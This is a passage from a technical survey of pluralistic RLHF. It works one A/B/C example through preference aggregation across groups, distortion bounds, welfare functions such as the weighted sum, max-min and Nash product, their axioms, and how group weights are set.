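Ratings express the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but they may not be comparable between people, because two people can use the same scale differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, give the example of one person whose ratings run from 0 to 10 and another whose ratings run from 90 to 100. They also warn that standardising each person's ratings may not make them comparable.

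A result that builds on one by Boutilier shows that averaging ratings is justified if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and gives those two outcomes the same utilities. In machine translation, a developer can come close to meeting this condition by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. Open-ended writing has no single best answer to use as the upper reference. The A/B/C example fails the condition because one group's best response is the other's worst. PRISM's rating slider gives everyone the same labels but doesn't ensure that everyone means the same thing by them.

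Statistical corrections can remove some of the differences in how people use a scale. *PEBS* (2026) observes that some raters compress a 0–100 scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. It recommends partial pooling, which estimates a correction for each rater but pulls it towards the average when the rater has given few ratings. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applied a similar idea to clinicians' ratings of answers to mental health questions. Its model gave each clinician an offset and a slope, and kept the slope between 0.5 and 2 to avoid erasing real disagreement. This model always ranked the answer preferred by the question's author among the top three of five, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it lower.

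That check makes sense when the author's answer is a reasonable standard for everyone. If one group really does care more, the correction could remove that difference along with the difference in rating habits.

Response times are another measure of preference strength, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts a person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give faster choices a larger gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

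Some people respond faster than others, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within a set of similar comparisons, such as those from one labeller. This makes the method more reliable but throws away any information about whether one person cares more than another. Response times can show that group 2's preference for B over A is stronger than its preference for C over B, but not how strong either is compared with group 1's preferences.

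### Harsanyi's theorem

Even with perfect measurements, the developer would need a reason to add utilities together. Aouad and colleagues appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about choices between lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies directly to choosing a policy.

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so each person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. He also assumes that the collective ranking of lotteries satisfies these axioms, and that it ranks two lotteries equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them. These assumptions imply that the collective ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities.

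The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that the collective value of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The collective value must be the same weighted average of the two collective values. Only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property for every pair of lotteries and every bias of the coin.

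The theorem doesn't supply comparable units. A person's preferences between lotteries determine a utility function only up to an added constant and a positive factor, so group 2's utilities could equally well be 0, 2 and 3 or 0, 6 and 9. A weight of 0.2 on the first set produces the same collective ranking as a weight of 0.067 on the second, so saying that group 2 has a weight of 0.2 means nothing until someone has fixed the units. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same point about ratings, noting that replacing one person's utility function with an equivalent one changes the average across people.

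In the A/B/C example, A, B and C can each come out best with suitable positive weights, and all three results satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. A developer who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem has a reason to use a weighted sum, but still needs a separate argument for the scale. A rule such as "equal range, weighted by population" is a moral judgement about how to count people.

Bradley-Terry rewards are estimated from how often people pick one response over another, while Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, so the two may not agree. If they do, group 2 should be indifferent between getting B for certain and having a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A. A developer could ask the group's members whether they are indifferent, but even a perfect match would confirm only the spacing within group 2's scale, not how that scale compares with another group's.

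### Distortion

Even if all people share a common scale, pooled comparisons don't determine average utility, because they barely reflect how strong a clear preference is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much this can reduce average utility.

It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same choice precision κ. Each comparison comes from a new person, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. Any method that sees one comparison per person must have a distortion of at least

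(κ/2) · (e^κ + 1) / (e^κ − 1).

At κ = 2, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 88% of cases. The best achievable average is then 1 × 8.39 / 6.39, or about 1.31, times the average that the best possible method can guarantee, so that method can guarantee only 76% of the best achievable average.

| κ | Lowest possible distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|
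| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more precise. How often people pick one response over another indicates how strongly they prefer it, as long as their choices are noisy. If they nearly always pick the response they prefer, a slight preference looks almost the same as a strong one.

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which a small minority strongly prefers one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. At κ = 2, suppose that 1.3% of people value response S at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the rest value S at 0 and every other response at 0.01. In every pair, each response wins half of the comparisons, so no method can identify S, although its average utility is 1.31 times that of the others. With many responses, a random guess would almost certainly miss it.

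This argument depends on having only one comparison from each person. With two or more, a method could detect that the same people keep choosing S. Halpern and colleagues report that under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. A developer with group labels can therefore avoid this limit, but still has the problem of making the groups' scales comparable. The framework avoids that problem by giving everyone the same range and precision.

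### Why Nash learning reaches the lowest distortion

Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two policies instead of turning the comparisons into rewards. Each policy gives a response, and the one whose response a random person prefers wins. The method looks for the equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against every other policy that the KL limit allows. In the A/B/C example without a KL limit, A beats both other responses, so Nash learning always gives A. It aims at the same average as RLHF and does nothing special for minorities.

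To derive its guarantee, one bounds the logistic curve with straight lines. If a person values two responses at u and v, both between 0 and 1, then

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(L · u − ℓ · v),

where L = 1/4 comes from the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Now compare the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must then also be at least zero, which means that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average utility. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ. At κ = 2, ℓ is 0.19 and L/ℓ is 1.31, exactly the lower bound.

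The argument works for any reference policy and any KL limit, because the best permitted policy is always one of the opponents. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to separate groups when the user's identity is available to the system.

### How badly RLHF can do

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the optimal factor, which is 1.72 at κ = 2. For large κ, the distortion is at least about κ, which is twice the optimum. These are worst cases, but in the A/B/C example, RLHF without a KL penalty gives the response with the best average.

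*Distortion of AI Alignment* shows that RLHF's distortion under a KL limit can grow exponentially with κ. The numbers below illustrate the construction at κ = 10, with three responses X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Z appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as X or Y. The scores of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Y beats Z 0.10% of the time and X only 0.06%, so the reward model scores Y higher. If the reference policy almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps Z rare, the trained policy can choose only between X and Y. RLHF chooses Y, even though its average utility is a hundredth of X's.

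The exponential loss requires comparison data that look very different from what the reference policy produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reanalysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the loss. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned rewards can be. In a representative case, the distortion of clipped RLHF is proportional to κ · B, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3.

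When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of κ, so it grows no faster than the lowest achievable distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down when it is judged by the population average. In practice, it therefore helps to collect comparisons between responses that the reference policy would actually give. Datasets such as PRISM may not meet this condition because they mix responses from many models.

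### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues look for a condition under which pooled labels are enough to identify the response with the higher average utility. They begin with an example where ordinary RLHF fails. Suppose 70% of people value a response 1 point above the alternative and 30% value it 10 points below. Its average utility is 2.3 points lower, but it wins 51% of the comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it higher.

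The proposed condition is symmetry, meaning that for every person whose values differ from the average in one direction, someone else's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Their effects on the choice frequencies then balance, so a response wins more than half of its comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher. Ordinary RLHF can still get the order wrong, because it fits a single set of scores to the exact frequencies.

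The sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with a count of the pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. A developer can make this change without tracking who gave which label. For linear rewards, the estimator recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length, and its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

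Aouad and colleagues tested the method on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real users, and did not force their preferences to be symmetric. The method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference vectors from 63° with ordinary RLHF to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. This suggests the method tolerates some asymmetry, at least in that simulated population.

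But the sign estimator doesn't fix the example that motivates it. The response that is 2.3 points worse still wins 51% of its comparisons, so the estimator ranks it first as well. Two groups of unequal size with different tastes can't satisfy the symmetry condition, which excludes the case of a small group with strong preferences. The estimator also assumes a common scale, because it relies on the same unit of noise for everyone.

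## Choosing the welfare function

Once the groups' rewards share a scale, every policy gives each group a utility, and the developer needs a rule for ranking policies overall. A welfare function provides one by combining the groups' utilities into a single number. The table shows which policy maximises each of the main welfare functions in the A/B/C example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no KL penalty.

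| Welfare function | Chance of A, B, C | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Nash product, counting from zero | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Nash product, counting from the reference policy | 0.07, 0.93, 0 | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Max-min and leximin | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

None of these rules ever gives C. Replacing B with A raises group 1's utility by 1 point and lowers group 2's by 2, and the rules differ in how often they give A instead of B.

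### The weighted sum

The weighted sum is

W = Σ w_g · u_g,

where u_g is the utility of group g and w_g is its welfare weight. Group 1's weight is four times group 2's, so gaining 1 point for group 1 at a cost of 2 points to group 2 looks like a good trade. It looks just as good when group 2 has almost nothing left, so the sum goes all the way to A.

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to use this rule, and its choice doesn't depend on where each group's zero lies.

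The main objection to a weighted sum is that the rate of exchange between rewards never changes. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal et al., 2025) describes two consequences. A few moderately good scores can offset one disastrous score, and training keeps trying to raise a reward that is already satisfactory. The paper proposes transforming each reward before adding them up. In the version that worked best, a reward r above a threshold τ becomes log(r − τ + 1), so further gains count for less and less, and a reward below the threshold becomes 2(r − τ), so each point of shortfall counts double. With a threshold of 1 in the A/B/C example, values of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.10, 0.69 and −2. The weighted total is then 0.48 for A and 0.69 for B, so B wins.

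The test used a small language model with two rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness, and applied a nonlinear transformation only to the harmlessness reward. A larger model judged the new answers more harmless than the baseline's in 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, and more helpful in 52%. The method therefore worked as designed. But because the two rewards represented qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, the result provides little evidence about which division between people is fair.

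Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, slightly overstate the problem when they say that weighted sums rule out policies that favour whichever objective is doing worst. In the example, the sum chooses B for any weight on group 1 between one third and two thirds. But the developer would have to know this range beforehand, because fixed weights don't respond when a group starts to do badly.

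### Max-min and leximin

Max-min judges a policy by its worst-off group:

W = min_g u_g.

Under the max-min rule, no majority, however large, can outvote a group that is doing badly, which is why MaxMin-RLHF uses it. The rule ignores the welfare weights, so a group with 0.1% of the population would count as much as one with 80%.

Critics object that max-min accepts any loss to a better-off group in return for any gain to the worst-off one. Suppose group 2 barely cares which response it gets and values A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while group 1 still values them at 3, 2 and 0. Max-min now gives C about 90% of the time and B the rest. Compared with always giving B, this raises group 2's utility from 0.10 to 0.19 and cuts group 1's from 2 to 0.19. Group 2 gets nearly everything it wants because its rewards are low under any policy.

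Max-min also ignores gains that don't raise the lowest utility. It treats utilities of (2, 2) and (2, 5) as equally good, although the second is better for group 2 and no worse for group 1. Leximin fixes this by comparing the lowest utilities first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on.

But a tiny change in one group's reward can reverse leximin's ranking. Leximin ranks (2, 100) above (2, 2), but ranks (1.999, 100) below (2, 2). Learned rewards will almost never tie exactly, and they aren't accurate to three decimal places, so small estimation errors will often decide which policy counts as fairer.

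### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies the groups' utilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

W = Π u_g^(w_g), or equivalently, maximise Σ w_g · log u_g.

Because of the logarithm, the rule compares percentage changes in utility. A 1% gain for group 1 makes up for a 4% loss to group 2, since group 1's weight is four times as large. This is like a weighted sum in which each group's effective weight is w_g / u_g, which grows as the group's utility falls. At the solution in the table, the effective weights are 0.8 / 2.4 = 1/3 for group 1 and 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6 for group 2. A 1-point gain for group 1 therefore offsets a 2-point loss to group 2, and the rule has no reason to trade further.

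The best argument for the product is that it ignores the scale of each group's rewards. If group 2's rewards triple, every policy's product grows by the same factor, 3^0.2, and the ranking doesn't change. A group therefore gains no influence just because it labels more consistently and so has larger rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give this as the product's main advantage over other rules. The drawback is that the product also ignores the difference in scale when group 2 really does care three times as much.

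The product's weakness is that its result depends on where the rewards' zero point is, which comparisons can't determine. The table shows what happens when the developer adds the same constant to all rewards of both groups before taking the product. Utilities are in the original units.

| Added constant | Chance of A | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
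| 3 or more | 100% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

When the added constant c is large, maximizing the Nash product is nearly the same as maximizing a weighted sum, because log(c + u) is almost linear in u. Even with no added constant, group 2 ends up with 1.2, less than the 1.67 it had before training.

Counting gains from the reference policy avoids both problems. This version, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises

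Π (u_g − u_g^ref)^(w_g)

over policies that make every group better off than the reference policy did. Any constant added to a group's rewards now cancels. In the example, group 1 gains 0.40 and group 2 gains 0.20.

However, the bargaining solution favors groups that the reference policy already serves well. Suppose the reference policy gave A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, so that group 1 started at 2.2 and group 2 at 1.0. The bargaining solution would then give group 1 2.44 and group 2 1.12, instead of 2.07 and 1.87. Group 2 would do much worse because the model served it badly before RLHF, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The rule also can't select a policy if none improves on the reference for every group.

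Zhong and colleagues study the product, the sum and max-min together, for cases where the developer knows which party gave each comparison and wants one policy for everybody. Their method estimates a reward model for each party using features that all parties share. It then works out how wrong each model could plausibly be, and picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. With M parties, n comparisons from each, d raw features and r shared ones, the welfare lost through estimation error is at most proportional to

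√( (r² + d · r² · log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n ),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The rate is the same for all three welfare functions. On this analysis, then, the amount of data needed is no reason to prefer one over another.

The Nash product needs a constant to keep every party's utility above zero, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. This constant must exceed the most that the rest of the reward could subtract, which makes the product behave more like the sum of utilities.

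They also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters and nine possible responses to each of three prompts. Their Nash policy came closer to the optimum than a policy trained on pooled comparisons, whether they measured welfare by the product, the sum or the minimum. This is good evidence for recording who gave each label, but not for choosing the Nash product over other welfare functions. Testing that choice would mean applying several welfare functions to the same reward models, which was not the purpose of the simulation.

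The Nash product and Nash learning from human feedback are both named after John Nash but have little else in common. Zhong and colleagues use a version of Nash learning for parties whose preferences form cycles, because such preferences can't be written as the utilities that the Nash product multiplies.

### Two families of compromise

The sum and max-min are the ends of a scale, and two families of functions fill in the space between them. Park and colleagues use the log of an average of exponentials:

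W_α(r) = (1/α) · log( average of e^(α·r_i) ).

The formula weights everyone equally. It gives the plain average at α = 0, approaches the minimum as α falls towards −∞, and approaches the maximum as α rises towards +∞. If the average instead uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the three responses score as follows.

| α | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 | 2.00 | 1.57 | A |
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | A |
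| −0.3 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.42 | A |
| −1 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 0.21 | B |
| −∞ | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at about α = −0.45. But the effect of α depends on the size of the rewards. If everyone had labelled with twice the precision, all the rewards would be twice as large, and α = −0.3 would select B instead of A. A developer who copies a value of α from another project may therefore adopt quite a different attitude to inequality.

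The second family is the power means, also called isoelastic welfare functions:

W_p(u) = ( Σ w_g · u_g^p )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

This is the weighted sum at p = 1, and it becomes the Nash product as p approaches 0 and max-min as p falls to −∞. In the example, with the zero point used in the table of values, the best policy gives A 100% of the time at p = 1, 67% at p = 0.5, 40% at p = 0, 22% at p = −1 and never at p = −∞, and gives B the rest of the time. Doubling everyone's rewards makes no difference, but adding a constant does, as with the Nash product.

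Zhong and colleagues credit earlier work by Bakker and colleagues, who in 2022 used power means in fine-tuning language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

A family of welfare functions with an adjustable parameter is useful for seeing how much a decision depends on one's attitude to inequality. If B wins for every α below −0.45, someone who favors α = −1 and someone who favors α = −5 will both choose B. Such a family is less useful for justifying a decision, because there is no natural value of α or p, and a developer who dislikes one result can keep adjusting the parameter until they get one they prefer.

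### The axioms behind the families

Both families come from nearly the same list of axioms, which Park and colleagues set out in an appendix:

- **Monotonicity.** Raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's makes the outcome better.
- **Symmetry.** Only the rewards matter, not who gets them.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in rewards don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents.** If someone gets the same reward from two outcomes, the size of that reward doesn't affect which outcome is better.
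- **The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle.** Moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged and the gap between them smaller, makes the outcome better.
- **Translation independence or scale independence.** Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive factor, leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged.

The two papers part ways on the last axiom. Park and colleagues require translation independence and Zhong and colleagues scale independence.

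With at least three people, monotonicity, continuity and independence of unconcerned agents imply that the ranking follows a sum Σ g_i(r_i), where each g_i is an increasing function of person i's reward r_i. By symmetry, everyone can have the same function g. If adding a constant to everyone's reward must not change the ranking, g has to be linear or exponential, which gives the family that Park and colleagues use. If multiplying everyone's reward by a positive constant must not change it, g has to be a power or a logarithm, which gives the power means.

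Monotonicity is worth stating because a linear reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank one response below another even when every labeller prefers the first, as Ge and colleagues showed in 2024. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) proposes a different fitting method that reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% on one real dataset. A monotone welfare function applied to each response's group rewards can't reverse a unanimous preference as long as those rewards are correct.

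Park and colleagues state that their whole family of welfare functions satisfies all six axioms, but the function with α = 1 violates the transfer principle. For two people, it gives rewards of (3, 0) a score of log((e³ + 1)/2), or about 2.36. This is higher than the score for an equal split of the same total, (1.5, 1.5), which is 1.5.

The same thing happens for every positive α. An extra point for someone who already has r adds an amount proportional to e^(α·r), which grows with r when α is positive, so extra reward counts most when it goes to the people who already have the most. At α = 0, transfers between people don't change total welfare, and only negative values favour equality. Park and colleagues' own observation that the rule approaches the maximum for large positive α already pointed to this problem, because the maximum depends only on the best-off person. Zhong and colleagues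 avoid the problem by requiring p ≤ 1, although at p = 1 transfers again make no difference.

It's easy to end up with a positive α by accident, for example when pooling the probabilities that people report in Park and colleagues' other method, because a plain average seems neutral. Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several responses, a plain average of the probabilities corresponds to α = 1 and a geometric mean to α = 0. (The match with α = 1 is exact when the sum of e^reward over the responses is the same for everyone, as it is here.) Group 1 would report 71%, 26% and 4% for A, B and C, and group 2 the reverse. With equal weights, the plain average is 37% for A, 26% for B and 37% for C, which puts the compromise, B, behind two responses that one group loves and the other can't stand. The geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100%, gives B 45% and the others 27% each.

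Park and colleagues' definition of translation independence allows a different constant for each person, and only the average passes that test. With equal weights and α = −1, B scores 2 and A scores 0.64. If the developer adds 5 to all of group 2's rewards, B scores 2.69 and A scores 3.57, which puts A ahead. This stronger version of translation independence matters in practice because separately trained reward models each have their own arbitrary constant. A developer using this family with any α other than 0 must therefore centre the rewards first.

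The table summarises how the rules behave when all groups have equal weights and, for the Nash product and the power means, all utilities are positive.

| | Same constant added for all groups | Separate constant for each group | Same factor for all groups | Separate factor for each group | More equal split of the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change choice | Indifferent |
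| Max-min | No effect | Can change choice | No effect | Can change choice | Better or indifferent |
| Leximin | No effect | Can change choice | No effect | Can change choice | Better |
| Log-mean-exp, α < 0 | No effect | Can change choice | Can change choice | Can change choice | Better |
| Log-mean-exp, α > 0 | No effect | Can change choice | Can change choice | Can change choice | Worse |
| Power mean, p < 1 and not 0 | Can change choice | Can change choice | No effect | Can change choice | Better |
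| Nash product from zero | Can change choice | Can change choice | No effect | No effect | Better |
| Nash product from the reference policy | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Better, for gains |

Leximin isn't a member of either family because it violates continuity. Park and colleagues call the limit α → −∞ leximin-based. That label is fair for comparing any two outcomes, since the formula ranks them as leximin does once α is sufficiently negative. But the formula's limiting value is the minimum, which doesn't break ties between outcomes that are equally good for their worst-off groups.

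Judged by this table alone, the Nash product from the reference policy is clearly the best rule. It's the only one whose choice stays the same even if we get the groups' scales and zeros wrong, and we can't learn either from comparisons. The difficulty is the moral question of whether a group's starting position under the reference policy should matter so much.

### Target sets

Xiong and Singh use power means to define a target set rather than an objective to maximise. The set contains every combination of utilities with W ≥ c, where c is a threshold they choose. They then look for the policy whose expected rewards, minus the KL penalty, are closest to that set in straight-line distance.

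Their groups all share the same scores for objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, but each group has its own weights on them, its own p and its own threshold. One possible goal is "consensus", which means getting as close as possible to the region where every group's threshold is met. The other is to minimise what they call "malfare", which combines the squared distances between the policy and each group's own target set. Malfare has an exponent q ≥ 1, and a higher q puts more emphasis on the group whose target is furthest away.

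A threshold is a natural way to express "good enough", which may be all that many people want from a chatbot. Its weakness is that the result depends on where the developer sets it. If the objectives are the two groups in the A/B/C example, with p = −∞ and a threshold of 1.5, the reference policy is already inside the target set because it gives both groups 1.67. There is then no reason to train, even though always giving B would be better for both groups.

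Xiong and Singh prove a bound on this kind of loss. If c* is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve, a policy found with threshold c has a minimum of at least c* − (√m + 1) · |c* − c|, where m is the number of objectives. With two objectives and a threshold that misses c* by 0.1, the policy's minimum is at most 0.24 below c*. So the method approximates max-min well if the developer already has a good estimate of the minimum that max-min would achieve.

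Power means also require non-negative rewards, but trained reward models routinely produce negative ones. One baseline in Xiong and Singh's experiments replaced negative rewards with zero before combining them. It was furthest from the target in nine of ten settings, probably because a reward stuck at zero gives training no signal about how to improve. Shifting the rewards upwards would avoid this, but the size of the shift would then affect the result.

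### One response at a time or on average

A developer can apply a welfare function to each response and then average the results, or first average each group's rewards over all responses and then apply the function to those averages. Both orders give the same result for the weighted sum, but they can lead to different policies for every other rule.

Suppose a prompt has only two responses. One gives group 1 a reward of 3 and group 2 a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss gives each group 1.5 on average. Max-min applied to these averages selects the coin toss, since any other policy leaves one group with less. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each response separately, then averages the results, every policy scores 0 because each response gives one group 0. The coin toss then scores no better than always giving group 1 its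 favourite.

The orders can also disagree when a compromise exists. In the A/B/C example with α = −1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Park and colleagues' formula always selects B when applied to each response (see the earlier table). When applied to average utilities, it selects A 23% of the time, and the groups' average utilities are 2.23 and 1.54.

The literature is divided, and papers that use the same name for a rule may not be using the same rule.

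| Work | Where the welfare function applies |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Each response |
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Each response |
| Zhong and colleagues | Average utilities, for policies that always answer a given prompt in the same way |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Average utilities |
| Xiong and Singh | Stated for each response, then optimised for average utilities |

The restriction in Zhong and colleagues' analysis matters for their opening example. Of two equal parties, one values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. They say that the Nash product and max-min select the middle response, which gives each party ½. But tossing a coin between the other two responses also gives each party ½ on average. If the policy may choose at random, as language models do, the middle response and the coin toss score equally under both rules. Applying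 either rule to each response, rather than to the parties' average values, would favour the middle one.

Which order is better depends on how people use the system. Someone who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions experiences something close to the average, so it may be fair for each group to get its way half the time. Averaging over prompts also lets a group give up questions it hardly cares about and get its way on those it cares about most. But if a single answer has serious consequences, or if everyone sees the same one, it's little comfort to the losing group that it could have won instead.

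Applying the welfare function to each response produces an ordinary reward, which the developer can use in standard RLHF. Applying it to each group's average utility makes the groups' effective weights change as training changes those utilities.

### Which rule people judge fair

Axioms can show that a rule is consistent, but if a policy has to serve everyone, people also need to accept how it was chosen. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to judge the compromises that the weighted sum and the Nash product produce for groups with conflicting preferences. Participants strongly preferred the Nash product's compromises.

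This is a reason to doubt that the sum is a neutral default, which is how most work on combining rewards treats it. A developer who uses the product still has to choose where to put its zero, and in the A/B/C example that choice determines whether group 2 ends up better or worse off than before training.

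## Setting the weight of each group

All of these welfare functions except max-min and leximin need a weight for each group, and the examples so far have mostly used the population shares, 0.8 and 0.2. If group 2 instead has weight w and group 1 has weight 1 − w, then under a weighted sum A scores 3(1 − w), B scores 2 and C scores 3w. A scores highest when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when w is above 2/3.

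| Group 2's weight | Best response | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A | 3 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | B | 2 | 2 |
| Above 2/3 | C | 0 | 3 |

Group 2 gets 0 points at a weight of 0.33 and 2 points at any weight from 0.34 to 0.66. The choice between two weights therefore matters only if they fall on opposite sides of this jump, as 0.3 and 0.4 do but 0.2 and 0.3 do not. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. With β = 0.1, raising w from 0.30 to 0.37 cuts the chance of A from 73% to 25% and raises group 2's utility from 0.54 to 1.50.

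### Shares of the labels, the population or the users

The easiest weight is each group's share of the labels, which roughly preserves the influence it had in the pooled model. The statistical argument for this weight is that the groups with the most labels have the most reliable reward models. But label shares mostly reflect who was easy to recruit. In PRISM, the UK and US samples make up 40% of the participants, although the two countries have about 5% of the world's population.

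Xiong and Singh point out that earlier work typically treats the weights as known. They propose learning the weight of each objective, such as harmlessness or humour, from how often people mention it. If groups were weighted the same way, each group's weight would again be its share of the labels, and the groups that gave the most feedback would count the most.

Weighting by population share treats every person equally, because the weighted sum of the groups' averages equals the average over all people. The sum also doesn't depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits group 1 into two groups of 40% each, every policy's total stays the same.

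The developer still has to choose the population. A company may prefer to count its users, but then high-income families would get most of the weight in the imagined chatbot for college applicants. User shares also depend on how well the model serves people. Suppose group 2 makes up 30% of users and a policy of always giving A drives half of that group away. Its share falls to 18%, which makes the developer even less likely to switch to B.

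Proportional weights also don't produce proportional results. In the example, group 2 has a weight of 0.2 but gets nothing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes making the policy reflect the population shares. A strictly proportional policy would output A 80% of the time and C 20%, giving group 1 a utility of 2.4 and group 2 a utility of 0.6. The paper's method infers the shares from pairwise comparisons without group labels, so it could work with existing datasets.

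Pooled comparisons do not determine each group's share of the population. Suppose labellers split 50/50 on every pair of responses. Half of them could rank the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, making B nobody's favourite. Or half could rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, making B the favourite of half the population. Both cases would produce the same labels. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* acknowledges that the problem is ill-conditioned and selects one solution by requiring proportionality and robustness.

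In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a related method that learns a set of reward functions. For any two responses, the fraction of functions that score the first higher must match the fraction of labellers who prefer it. Both populations in the 50/50 case meet this condition, so a set of functions can meet it and still get the shares wrong.

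### Equal weight for each group

Equal weights make sense if the groups are parties in their own right, such as countries or religions, and the developer doesn't want the largest to outvote the rest. In the example, both groups get 1/2, and B wins.

This result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose the developer splits group 1 into younger and older members, who want the same things. The three groups now get equal weight, so group 2's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and A ties with B. The table shows the results of other splits.

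| Number of groups formed from group 1 | Number of groups formed from group 2 | Total weight of group 2's members | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | B and C tie |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 | C |

People's preferences and the number of people who hold them are the same in every row. Real categories can also be divided in many ways. A developer could list Christians as one group or list Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians separately, and someone has to set the number of clusters for an algorithm that groups people by their choices.

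Merging groups whose reward models are nearly identical would undo the splits in the table, but someone would have to decide how similar the models must be. Splitting a group into identical parts doesn't affect max-min, because the lowest utility stays the same. A split that separates people who want different things can still affect it.

### Extra weight for small or badly served groups

Weighting groups by population can leave a small group with nothing, while weighting them equally can give a tiny group as much say as a huge one. One compromise is to weight each group by the square root of its size, a rule that reformers have proposed for votes between countries of unequal size. In the example, this gives group 2 a weight of exactly 1/3, at which A and B tie. A slightly different formula would break the tie in favor of A or B, and it's hard to see why any particular formula should be the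 right one.

A developer could instead decide what each group must get and derive the weights from that, which is how a welfare floor implies weights. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies this approach for the related problem of dividing a limited amount of feedback between people. If the groups don't overlap and all their requirements can be met at once, suitable weights produce an allocation that meets them and keeps average utility as high as the requirements permit.

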